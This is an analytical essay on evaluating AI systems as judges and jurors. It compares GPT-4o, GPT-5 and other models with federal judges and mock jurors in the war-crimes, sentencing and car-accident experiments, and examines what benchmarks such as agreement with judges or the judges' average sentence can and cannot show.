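The categories overlap. The juror in *Peña-Rodriguez* presented his prejudice as experience, saying he had learned about Mexican men as a law-enforcement officer. Jurors are supposed to draw on their experience, but they may not use race. The law is divided about other accusations, which had by far the largest effect on the models. Courts often exclude evidence of other offences because it may persuade jurors that the defendant is a bad man, but a federal rule specifically allows evidence of other sexual assaults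 in sexual-assault trials.

Even the influences that the law clearly rejects are difficult to remove. If a machine convicts 24 of every 100 white defendants and 17 of every 100 Black defendants on the same evidence, the law requires the two rates to be equal, but setting both to 17, 24 or anything in between would satisfy the ban on racial bias. The preference for avoiding wrongful convictions is a reason to choose 17. However, if jurors acquitted some Black defendants because they took the accusers less seriously in those cases, choosing 17 would extend that injustice to more accusers.

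A fairer method is to show lay people a transcript that does not mention race and use their conviction rate, so that jurors rather than an engineer determine the number. This works only if nothing else in the transcript reveals race. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, without being told the speakers' race. Armour thinks that trying to ignore race makes discrimination worse, and that jurors do better when they consciously confront their stereotypes. Jurors who have been warned about prejudice may convict at a different rate from jurors who don't know the defendant's race, and one could argue for either as the corrected rate.

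### Who decides the open questions

If nobody else decides whether prejudice is part of the standard, the developer will do so by choosing the training data and the safety rules. Proponents of the constitutive view warn against this outcome, and it is the least defensible one because the parties to a trial may not know that anyone has made a choice.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide general questions, such as whether other accusations should count, and they already do so when they write rules of evidence. Appellate courts can deal with narrower questions through jury instructions, for instance by telling jurors what a long delay does and does not suggest. But if judges settled every open question, the corrected lay verdict would gradually become the judges' verdict, and there would be no reason to consult lay people.

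Researchers could put some questions back to lay people. They could show jurors that the order of the evidence had changed their verdicts, for example, and ask whether they wanted it to. Most would probably say no, but many might defend their reaction to a defendant's remorse. Corrections based on these answers would have the jurors' own authority, which answers much of the objection about engineers.

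People may still give the respectable answer when someone is watching, and comparing two cases can change a judgment without removing its prejudice. When Sun and colleagues showed each model two transcripts side by side, GPT-o1 rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty than the dentist, although the models had convicted the dentist more often when they judged each case separately. It is not obvious which judgment a corrected verdict should use.

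The European Union's AI Act avoids part of the problem by classifying AI systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk and requiring a human to make the final decision. That person can overrule the system and apply the mercy or suspicion that its designers left out. But the system's recommendation still depends on how its designers answered the open questions, so the person needs to know their answers.

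## GPT-4o and federal judges on a war-crimes appeal

GPT-4o convicted white defendants more readily than Black ones in the mock sexual-assault trial, although the law forbids jurors to consider race. On a war-crimes appeal, the defendant's likeability affected federal judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, even though it was just as irrelevant to guilt. The researchers who compared the judges with the model nevertheless suspected that the judges were better at the job.

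### Two generals and one legal question

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal, adapted from a real case, at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a state next to Bosnia. He had organised ammunition, fuel and officers' pay for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years.

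The only legal question in the appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that the defendant's help was not, so he had to go free if the law had this requirement.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things. One was which of two earlier decisions by the same appeals court a judge received as precedent. Neither decision settled the matter. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, which described aiding and abetting as "specifically directed" acts, but only in passing, while explaining a different kind of liability. Others received *Šainović*, which rejected specific direction as a requirement after a long discussion, though in a case about a commander who had been at the scene of the crimes.

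The experiment's other variable was the defendant. Ante Horvat, a Croat, expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, mocked the tribunal and said in court that he was sorry only that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". Both men had given the same help with the same knowledge. Law professors who answered a short survey expected the precedent to influence the judges more than the defendant would.

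The professors were wrong. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* prints every judge's vote and reasons, and the votes add up as follows.

| Version of the case | Judges | Affirmed the conviction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (regretful) | 17 | 7 | 41.2% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Precedent favouring the defendant | 14 | 9 | 64.3% |
| Precedent favouring the prosecution | 18 | 11 | 61.1% |

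The affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference observed was in the wrong direction.

Three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since they voted to reverse but gave reasons for affirming. Correcting their votes narrows the gap between the defendants to 40 points. With only 14 judges in one group and 18 in the other, the experiment could also have missed a precedent effect of as much as 30 points. Spamann and Klöhn's original abstract gives the number of judges as 32, as the table does, but later work on the same experiment, including the replication with GPT-4o, gives 31.

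A larger version of the experiment suggests that the sympathy effect is real but much smaller. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries. The two defendants' affirmance rates differed by nine points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Precedent made a difference of five or six points, although some judges outside the United States received a disguised copy of the tribunal's own ruling on the same facts. The sample includes 29 of the American judges, and if their gap was still around 45 points, the gap among the other 270 must have been only about five. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence of a sympathy effect when they tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case.

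### Reasons that leave out the defendant

The judges in the original experiment wrote about the statute, the precedent and the danger of letting generals hide behind their rank. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' reasons did not mention the defendants' characters. A judge who voted to convict Horvat came closest, dismissing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and according to the appendix, ten followed it and ten did not. *Šainović* was the same decision in every file that contained it, but all five judges who discussed it in Vuković's case followed it, while three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did not. Read alone, each opinion looks like an ordinary legal argument about how far an earlier case applies. The pattern appears only when the opinions are compared, and eleven judges are too few to be sure of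 it.

### GPT-4o on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the four versions of the case. They found that precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules or precedent, regardless of sympathy or consequences.

This was the opposite of how the federal judges behaved, but it closely matched the behavior of law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the same experiment on 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and were not swayed by the defendant's character.

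Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had Anthropic's Claude write and then lightly edited, gives this account and suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.

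That goes well beyond the evidence, which is that a few prompts failed. Different training might have succeeded. Language models are also not formalists in general. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, like people, considered a rule's purpose as well as its text when deciding whether somebody had broken it. Wu found that a defendant's emotional appeal can backfire with simulated jurors, who may take it as a sign of guilt. GPT-4o treated defendants differently by race.

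Posner and Saran also write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This claim is fair about sympathy but doubtful about precedent. No legal theory makes a general guilty of aiding a massacre because of his later opinions. On precedent, however, one judge set *Vasiljević* aside because its definition "was dicta and is not binding here". Dicta are remarks that a court did not need to reach its decision, and a lawyer could respectably make this argument. A model that acquits because of those remarks gives great weight to a sentence that courts may disregard, and calling that accurate assumes an answer to the question on appeal. The later GPT-5 experiment, on a car accident, used a case with a clearer legal answer.

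### What agreement with the judges would reward

A court could choose the AI judge that agreed most often with federal judges. The table applies that test to three crude machines by counting how many of the 32 judges each would have matched. The first always follows the precedent, the second convicts the unpleasant general and frees the pleasant one, and the third affirms every conviction.

| Machine | Votes as entered | After correcting three apparent slips |
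|---|---|---|
| Follows the precedent | 16 | 15 |
| Goes by the defendant's character | 23 | 22 |
| Always affirms | 20 | 23 |

The machine that follows the legal materials does no better than chance. The machine that decides guilt by personality and the one that reads nothing both easily beat it on either measure.

This ranking is reassuring if judges are right to respond to character, but if they are wrong, it ranks a machine higher for copying their mistake. More data on agreement could not show which is true, because the votes are the same in both cases. A court would first need a view about whether character should have mattered, and could then test the machine against that view directly.

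### Departing from a rule

Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote the newspaper columnist Jason Willick, who thought the result showed either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". They also quote Posner and Saran, who answer that the judges' "apparent weakness" is "actually a strength" because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome.

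The general idea is sound. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, as Hart pointed out, so any rule will sometimes produce a result its makers would have hated. A judge who notices can narrow the rule or find an exception. A machine that never does this will be unjust in those cases, and its perfect consistency will make things worse.

The judges' votes in this experiment are hard to see that way. Requiring specific direction might let too many guilty commanders go free, which would be a good reason to reject the requirement. But that reason applies equally to both generals, whose help reached forces that shelled a city and massacred civilians. If a court rejects the requirement in order to convict Vuković, Horvat is also guilty under the resulting rule.

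A better defence is that remorse does matter morally, and courts may consider it when they choose a sentence. But the judges were instructed to decide only whether the defendant was guilty. A judge who thought 27 years too long for a repentant man of about 70 could spare him only by reversing the conviction, which many people would admire as merciful even if it is bad law.

Some judges may instead have convicted Vuković because of what he had said. The experiment had no neutral defendant, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from mercy towards Horvat and how much from anger at Vuković. The defendants also differed in more than remorse, since Horvat had met NATO officers to coordinate a no-fly zone against the Serbs. If American judges were reacting to nationality or to which side a man had been on, the effect is comparable to the race effect in the mock jury, and few people would consider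 it wise.

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) note in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put their feelings towards litigants aside. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that when the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

Norton's footnote gives the parties and the higher court something to answer. A judge who calls a rule unjust in a particular case and explains why risks having that reason shown to be bad, while a judge whose vote depends on an unmentioned dislike avoids that risk. This is the strongest objection to treating the experiment's judges as examples of wise departure from rules. Showing that departures are a strength would require cases in which the rule itself leads to injustice, which Katz and Zamir's later experiments were designed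 to provide.

### The argument from law students

Posner and Saran's second argument does not depend on any view about sympathy. GPT-4o decided almost the same way as the students, and professional judges are better at judging than students. So, they write, unless students are the better judges, "we are forced to conclude that GPT is a worse judge than the professionals".

Judges are better than students at judging as a whole, but they may be better at managing a trial or spotting a weak argument and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Similarly, experienced drivers are safer than learners, yet learners check their mirrors more often, and a self-driving car is no worse for checking them as often as a learner does. The argument depends on responding to character being one of the skills that judges acquire with experience, and the experiment provides no evidence of this. Experience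 could equally have made them confident enough to trust their reactions to people.

Another experiment makes the comparison look even less useful. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges and to lawyers, law students and members of the public. Cultural values swayed the students' answers but not those of the judges and lawyers. The professionals stood out for keeping an irrelevant influence out of their decisions, whereas Posner and Saran treat letting one in as a professional skill. The two influences are different, since one comes from the judge's politics and the other from the defendant's character. Still, students evidently don't differ from judges in the same way on every task, so a model that resembles students on one task may resemble judges on another.

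Posner reasons differently about grading exams. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, he does not treat human grades as a gold standard, because professors get tired and their first grades influence later ones. When a professor and a machine disagree, either could be wrong, and the same is surely true of a judge and a machine.

### The paradox of the official story

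University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner proposed an explanation for why GPT-4o was stricter than the judges whose opinions it had learned from. In his account, models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, but have no access to the judges' actual motives. Posner calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story".

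If a developer trained a model only on the written reasons of the judges in the war-crimes experiment, the model would learn to discuss dicta, the wording of the statute and the risk of criminalising military aid. It would have almost nothing from which to learn that a general's character matters, so it would get worse at predicting the judges' votes as it got better at imitating their writing.

This can happen without judges lying, since they may not know what influenced them. Spamann and colleagues add that judges must project a certain image to keep their legitimacy, which makes their opinions problematic evidence of how they think.

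Posner treats the gap as a limitation of AI. But the official story is also a standard for how judges ought to decide, and GPT-4o met that standard on sympathy when the judges did not. Anyone who thinks the story is a polite fiction that hides better judgment will want a machine to learn that judgment, while anyone who thinks litigants are entitled to judges who meet the standard will want the machine to apply it literally.

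The paradox is a plausible but incomplete explanation of the results. Published opinions contain facts and outcomes as well as reasons, so if unpleasant defendants lose more often, a model could learn that pattern even though no judge admits to it. GPT-4o seems to have learned a similar pattern about race, even though that is not part of the official account of judging. Nobody has shown why it would learn one unofficial pattern and not another, though its developer's efforts to make it impartial may be part of the reason.

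Posner also worries that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions. That is a fair worry in general, but on sympathy GPT-4o's reasons were more accurate than the judges'. It wrote that the defendant's sympathetic qualities were irrelevant, and its decisions stayed the same when the defendant changed. The judges did not mention the defendant's character in their reasons, but their votes varied with it.

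This is a problem for *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), which argues that we should accept AI judges if they can write opinions as persuasive as a human judge's. Most of the war-crimes judges wrote competent legal reasons, and a reader who relied on those reasons would never have suspected that the defendant's personality mattered. A persuasive opinion shows that a decision can be defended, but to find out what produced the decision, we have to change a fact and see whether the outcome changes.

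Even so, Posner wants humans to decide close cases and "flip the coin so we can argue about it". Arguing with a judge is worthwhile, and a losing party may accept a person's decision more readily than a machine's. But the lawyers for Horvat and Vuković could have challenged only the reasons they received.

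## Criminal sentences measured against the average judge

Posner and Saran took GPT-4o's distance from the federal judges as a sign that it judged worse than the judges did. A study of criminal sentencing also measured how far models were from judges, but concluded that the models judged better because their sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

### Two crimes and 123 retired judges

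In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), published in *Justice Quarterly*, Perry, Elyoseph, Solomon and colleagues compared sentences given by 123 retired judges with those given by GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Their prompts either gave the models the task alone, added a few worked examples first, or told them to reason step by step.

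The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Perry and colleagues measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which they called a "conservative benchmark", while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model deviated less from this average than the judges did. The researchers reasoned that models that beat even this minimal standard are "closer to any plausible ground truth", and concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

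The benchmark can reasonably be called conservative because the judges' mean squared distance from their own average is smaller than from any other sentence. If the right sentence differs from that average, the judges' error is larger than measured. But the model's error would also change, and could grow by more.

### Bias, spread and the missing term

Suppose three judges give sentences that are 8, 10 and 12 months too long. The squares of these errors are 64, 100 and 144, which average 102.7. That figure has two parts. The judges are 10 months too severe on average, which contributes 10² = 100, and they are scattered around their own average, which contributes the other 2.7. This is true of any set of sentences:

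average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the group's average to the right sentence, and variance is the average squared distance from the group's own average.

Let b be the judges' shared bias and σ their spread, meaning the square root of their variance. Let the model's average be d months above the judges' average, with spread s. Then

judges' error = b² + σ²

model's error = (b + d)² + s² = b² + 2bd + d² + s²

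Since b² appears in both, the model is nearer the right sentence only if

2bd + d² + s² < σ²

Comparing the model with the judges' average instead tests whether d² + s² < σ², which leaves out the term 2bd. That term is zero if the judges have no shared bias or if the model's average matches theirs. It is positive, and counts against the model, if the model's average errs in the same direction as the judges' average, but by more.

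In the following examples, the judges' spread is 5 months and the model's is 1 month, so the judges' average squared distance from their own average is 25 in every row. The last row shows a model with no lean of its own.

| Judges' shared bias (b) | Model's shift (d) | Model's error against the judges' average | Judges' error against the right sentence | Model's error against the right sentence |
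|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| +10 | +4 | 17 | 125 | 197 |
| +10 | −4 | 17 | 125 | 37 |
| +10 | 0 | 1 | 125 | 101 |

If judges have no shared bias, a model that is closer than they are to the average sentence is also closer to the right one. But suppose the judges' sentences are on average 10 months too long and the model's are 4 months longer still. The model then has a lower mean squared error than the judges when measured from the average sentence (17 versus 25), but a higher one when measured from the right sentence (197 versus 125). If the model's sentences were instead 4 months shorter than the judges' average, its error measured from that average would still be 17, but it would be far more accurate than the judges.

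The conclusion can fail even if the judges' average is off by less than 10 months. If the model's average is 4 months above the judges', a shared bias of one month among the judges is enough to make the two equally accurate. With a judges' average of 60 months, the model is more accurate only if the right sentence is above 59 months. It would be hard to call 58 months implausible when the judges typically differ from their average by 5. A model only one month above the judges would remain more accurate until their bias passed 11.5 months. The strength of the study's conclusion therefore depends on how far each model's average was from the judges'. A single figure for deviation combines that distance with the model's spread.

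The test is also easy to pass. A model that always gives the same sentence beats the judges if that sentence is within one σ of their average. If judges' sentences follow a bell curve, about 68 of every 100 judges are that close to the average, and any one of them would also pass if a court had that judge sentence everybody.

### How far models lean

Some studies find little difference in severity between the models' sentences and the courts'. One is *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of real criminal cases, which also found that the models were consistent with themselves and with one another. If d is close to zero, the models are more accurate than a typical judge however biased the judges are, as in the last row of the table, but they also have all of the judges' bias.

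*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) gave 150 Israeli parole cases to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases and consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. Whether that lean is an error depends on whether the human decisions were too strict.

Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models with lay people on what quantities are reasonable. The models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions, though the shift was extreme on only four. When asked what share of its profits a car maker should spend on extra safety, half of the people answered within 5 percentage points of their median. The models' median was 10 points lower, and half of their answers were within 2 points of it, so they agreed closely with one another on a figure that most people would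 have thought too low.

Models are not always closer than the typical person to the average human answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recalculates the results of another legal experiment, by a researcher named Choi. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, while the typical person was 21 to 23 points from it. A model's advantage in sentencing may therefore be due in good part to how much the judges disagreed.

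That disagreement may come partly from the method. In *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025), Uhl and Pickett criticise studies that ask judges about short hypothetical cases, because the cases lack detail and nothing depends on the answers. Judges who skim a case before choosing a sentence add to σ, and a larger σ makes it easier for a model to beat the judges.

To avoid this problem, they used a Polish examination for judicial candidates. All 232 candidates had 390 minutes to study the same court file of more than 100 pages, pass sentence and justify it, and their careers depended on the result. Their sentences still varied widely. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% prison without suspension and 5% a fine. Inattention therefore can't be the whole explanation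 for judges' disagreement. The result also makes the average seem a less natural benchmark, because averaging a fine and a prison term requires first deciding how many months in prison the fine is equivalent to.

### Detecting an error that judges share

Adding more judges would make the average more precise but would not bring it closer to the right sentence. With a spread of 5 months, the average of 123 judges is already within about half a month of what a much larger group would give (5 ÷ √123 = 0.45). The agreement rate between judge and jury has the same limitation, because errors that both make count as agreement.

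Outcomes outside the courtroom can reveal such errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on bail, where a judge predicts whether a defendant will come back to court or be arrested again. In the best-known study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. A later analysis of the same data estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Judges who make the same mistake will agree with one another, and a model near their average will probably make it too.

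Outcomes have also revealed machines' errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study that found a widely used risk score's recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsher than the judges' own decisions.

Changing something irrelevant can also expose a bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments on anchoring, the influence of a number a person has just seen. In one, by Englich and colleagues (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled a high number gave longer sentences for the same crime. The gap between the groups sets a minimum on the error even though nobody knows the right sentence. If their averages are 6 months apart, at least one must be 3 months or more from the right sentence. In a real court the anchor is more likely to be the sentence the prosecutor asks for. Every judge who hears the case hears the same request,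 so its effect would move their average without adding to their spread.

Neither method gives the size of b for a rape sentence. In the bail study, judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so a researcher could count their mistakes. A prison sentence also punishes, and no later event shows how much punishment an offender deserved. Someone who thinks prison should mainly prevent further crime may find the judges' average too long, while someone who thinks it should match the gravity of the offence may find it too short. They would then disagree about the sign of b, and so about whether the same model makes sentencing better or worse.

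The legal scholar Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing machines with present practice, not with an ideal that no court has met. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, accepts that an incremental improvement is worth having but replies that we must know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement. The formula supports this objection whenever the model's average differs from the judges'. The only way around the objection is to define the right sentence as the average of what judges give. That makes b zero, but it is hard to reconcile with the admission that the correct sentence is unknown.

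### Less noise as a gain in itself

The case for consistent machines can rest on equal treatment rather than accuracy. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get the same sentence, and in most courts they don't choose their judge. According to the bank UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that noise, or unwanted variation in judgments, could do as much damage as bias, and he regarded justice as the most dramatic example. Uhl and Pickett call sentencing "closer to roulette than to justice". An offender who gets a year in prison where another judge would have given probation has a complaint, even if the average sentence across all judges is exactly right.

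Noise also adds to error, however large the bias is. In the table, the model that copies the judges' average with little spread is just as biased as the judges but has an error of 101, compared with their 125. In the bail study, a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions, without any information about later crimes, also did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Averaging the sentences of several judges would achieve much of the same gain without a machine. With three independent judges who have the same bias and spread, the error of the average is 100 + 25 ÷ 3, or about 108, though a court would have to pay for all three.

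*The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the criminal-law blog Simple Justice, argues that methods for reducing noise make sentences more consistent by sacrificing individual assessment. This objection doesn't apply to the Polish examination, because all 232 candidates were assessing the same individual. But a machine that gave every violent offender 60 months would be perfectly consistent while ignoring all the differences between offenders. Two fictional cases are too few to show whether a model adjusts its sentences to the offender as a good judge would.

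The best argument for consistency is that a consistent error is easier to correct. Suppose a court finds that its judges are 10 months too severe on average and the model 14 months too severe, and subtracts those amounts from their sentences. The model's error falls from 197 to 1, but the judges still have an error of 25 because the court cannot tell which of them were above their average in a particular case.

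### The same error for everyone

Until somebody finds the error, however, it affects every offender. If judges sentence 1,000 offenders to an average of 10 months too long, the offenders together serve 10,000 months more than they should. A model that copied the average judge without noise would spread those extra months equally but remove none of them, and a model 4 months more severe than the average judge would add another 4,000. The squared measure makes noise look worse than these totals do because it counts 20 extra months for one person as worse than 10 extra months for each of two people. Many people would agree, but that is a judgment about justice built into the measure.

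Noise also spares some offenders an excessive sentence. If judges' sentences are on average 10 months too long, with a standard deviation of 10 months, about one offender in six gets the right sentence or less. Nobody would design a court to work this way, but an offender whom a uniform system sentences too harshly has no chance of getting a more lenient judge, and his lawyer can't point to similar offenders who got less.

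Hu et al. (2026), in *LLMS on TRIAL*, found a related pattern when they tested the judicial fairness of language models. Less consistent models tended to be less biased, while models that predicted more accurately tended to be more biased. This correlation does not show that inconsistency makes a model fairer, and random answers would hide a bias as well as reduce it. Uhl likewise suggests that noise and bias may hide each other among human judges. But a developer who selects the most consistent model, or the best predictor of past sentences, could be selecting a more biased one without noticing.

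Uniform decisions may also make a shared error harder to find. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which court records don't contain. They could do this partly because the courts had randomly assigned cases to judges who differed in leniency, so lenient judges released people similar to those whom strict judges jailed. That comparison would have been impossible if one model had decided every case in the same way. A court system that relied on a single model could keep some of this evidence by having human judges decide a random share of cases without seeing the model's answer.

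## GPT-5 and federal judges on a car accident: the legally correct answer

Nobody knew the correct sentence in the sentencing study, so Perry and colleagues used the judges' average instead. Klerman and Spamann avoided that problem by writing a lawsuit that was meant to have a legally correct answer, then checking how many federal judges reached it. Posner and Saran later gave the same lawsuit to OpenAI's GPT-5, which reached that answer every time.

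### Two states' laws and two ways to choose

The 61 judges had 50 minutes to decide a claim arising from a car accident. The plaintiff was a passenger and a friend was driving, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. In some versions the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, and in the others the states were reversed. Only one of the two states capped the damages, so the value of the claim depended on which state's law applied.

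The case was before a court in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to follow that state's method for choosing between the two laws. Wyoming used a rule, *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota used a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both parties come from the same state, that state usually has the most significant relationship, at least on a question such as a damages cap.

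| Accident | Parties' home | Law that applies under Wyoming's rule | Law that applies under South Dakota's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |

Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Three factors with two values each make eight versions of the case, so only seven or eight judges decided each one.

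Under this design, anyone who ignores the forum's law scores about 50%, whatever they do instead. A judge who always applied the law of the accident state would be right in all the Wyoming cases and wrong in all the South Dakota ones. A judge who always chose the state without a cap, to compensate the plaintiff in full, would also be right half the time.

### What the judges did

Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% of the judges followed the law under the rule, but fewer than half did under the standard. Judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the state where the accident happened, as if they were applying Wyoming's rule. The parties' likeability made no detectable difference, but the judges leaned towards plaintiffs under both methods, and many awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

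Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reported weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions and stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but their published article describes the evidence for both claims as weak at best. One explanation for the weak evidence is that nobody would review these decisions, whereas a judge who ignores Wyoming's rule in a real case can expect the losing side to appeal.

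### GPT-5 on the same accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) reran the experiment with language models as the judges. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of their decisions, regardless of the forum. Some other models departed from the law, as the human judges did. By Posner and Saran's count, the human judges followed the law 52% of the time, barely above the 50% they would have scored by ignoring the forum.

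The 52% is hard to reconcile with the 77% for Wyoming. If half the judges sat in each state, the two figures imply only about 27% followed the law in South Dakota. A 50-point gap between groups of about 30 judges would be far too large to attribute to chance, yet Posner and Saran describe the difference between rule and standard as statistically insignificant. The two papers probably scored some of the judges' answers differently. Either way, GPT-5 did much better than the judges.

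GPT-5 may have seen the correct answers in training, because Klerman and Spamann's draft, which discusses them, had been public for years. But the question is not difficult for someone who knows the two methods and reads the facts carefully, so a strong model would probably have answered it correctly anyway. The judges' errors are more surprising. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said in the April 2026 lecture that the judges sometimes got the facts wrong as well as the law.

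### When a departure from the law is an error

Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, following Klerman and Spamann. Under Wyoming's rule, there is little room to dispute what counts as an error, because the correct answer depends on whether the accident happened in Kansas.

Even so, courts have avoided the rule when they disliked a cap. In *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961), a New York passenger died in a plane crash in Massachusetts, which then limited damages for a death to $15,000. New York's highest court refused to apply the limit, partly because it offended New York's public policy. The judges in the experiment did not have that excuse, because New York was protecting its own resident, whereas Wyoming had no connection with either friend.

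The definition is more doubtful under South Dakota's standard, which comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a 1971 summary by the American Law Institute. The Restatement lists four connections to consider: where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. Two of these favour the accident state and two favour the home state, but the Restatement tells courts to weigh them by their importance to the issue rather than count them. A damages cap decides whether the passenger or the driver bears a loss, which is mainly the concern of the state where both live. That is a good argument for the answer Posner and Saran treat as correct. But the Restatement also starts from the law of the place of injury in personal-injury cases, and displaces it only if another state has a more significant relationship.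 A judge who thought the home state's connection too weak to displace that law would still be making a legal argument, though a weaker one.

Posner and Saran concede that such judges "may be exercising the discretion the standard affords". If every answer under the standard counts as lawful, the judges score 100% in those cases and 77% in the cases with a rule, for an average of about 89%. GPT-5's lead then shrinks from 48 points to 11, all of it from the cases with a rule.

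That calculation probably favors the judges too much. Discretion under this standard means weighing the connections, and judges who chose the accident state because that was the method they knew did not weigh them, though their result may still have been one the standard allowed. Disagreement among the judges also doesn't show that they paid closer attention to the case than GPT-5 did, since all the judges who received the same version had the same facts.

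### What an appellate court would ask

Which state's law applies is a question of law, so American appellate courts generally decide it without deferring to the trial judge, except on underlying facts such as where the parties lived. A trial judge in South Dakota therefore has less freedom than the word "discretion" suggests, although the appellate judges would have to apply the same vague standard.

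Appellate judges reviewing a jury's finding that a driver was careless ask only whether fair-minded people could have reached it, as in *Schulz*. In a criminal case, under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), they ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. When a trial judge has found the facts without a jury, the findings stand unless they are clearly erroneous, and the Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that a choice between two permissible views of the evidence cannot be clearly erroneous. Appellate judges do not decide under any of these tests whether the verdict was the best one, because they did not see the witnesses and the law gave the decision to someone else.

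A researcher could grade machines in the same way. For each case, lawyers would list the verdicts that an appellate court would let stand, and the machine would pass if its verdict was on the list. In the case of the van in the fog, it would pass by ordering the company to pay $40,000 or nothing, and fail by ordering $20,000. This test has advantages over counting votes because it does not penalize a machine for siding with a respectable minority of jurors, and it holds the machine to the standard that courts already apply to juries.

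Unfortunately, the test is very easy to pass. Suppose real juries would find for the plaintiff in about 60 of 100 lawsuits like the van case. All four machines below would get a perfect score.

| Machine | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Verdicts within the permissible range |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | About 50 | 100 |
| Always finds for the defendant | 0 | 100 |
| Always finds for the plaintiff | 100 | 100 |
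| Finds for the plaintiff only if she is white | Depends on who sues | 100 |

The second and third machines are realistic. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and compensating the other party in full. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Lawyers and economists have argued both sides of this question for decades, so either piece of advice is defensible. But which side a company heard would depend almost entirely on whether it consulted GPT-5 or Claude.

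The same problem arises with damages. Suppose an appellate court would uphold any award for a broken leg from $50,000 to $300,000, and juries would award $150,000 on average. A machine that always awards $50,000 stays within that range, but over 100 cases the injured people would receive $10 million less in total than juries would have awarded, and none of them would have grounds for appeal.

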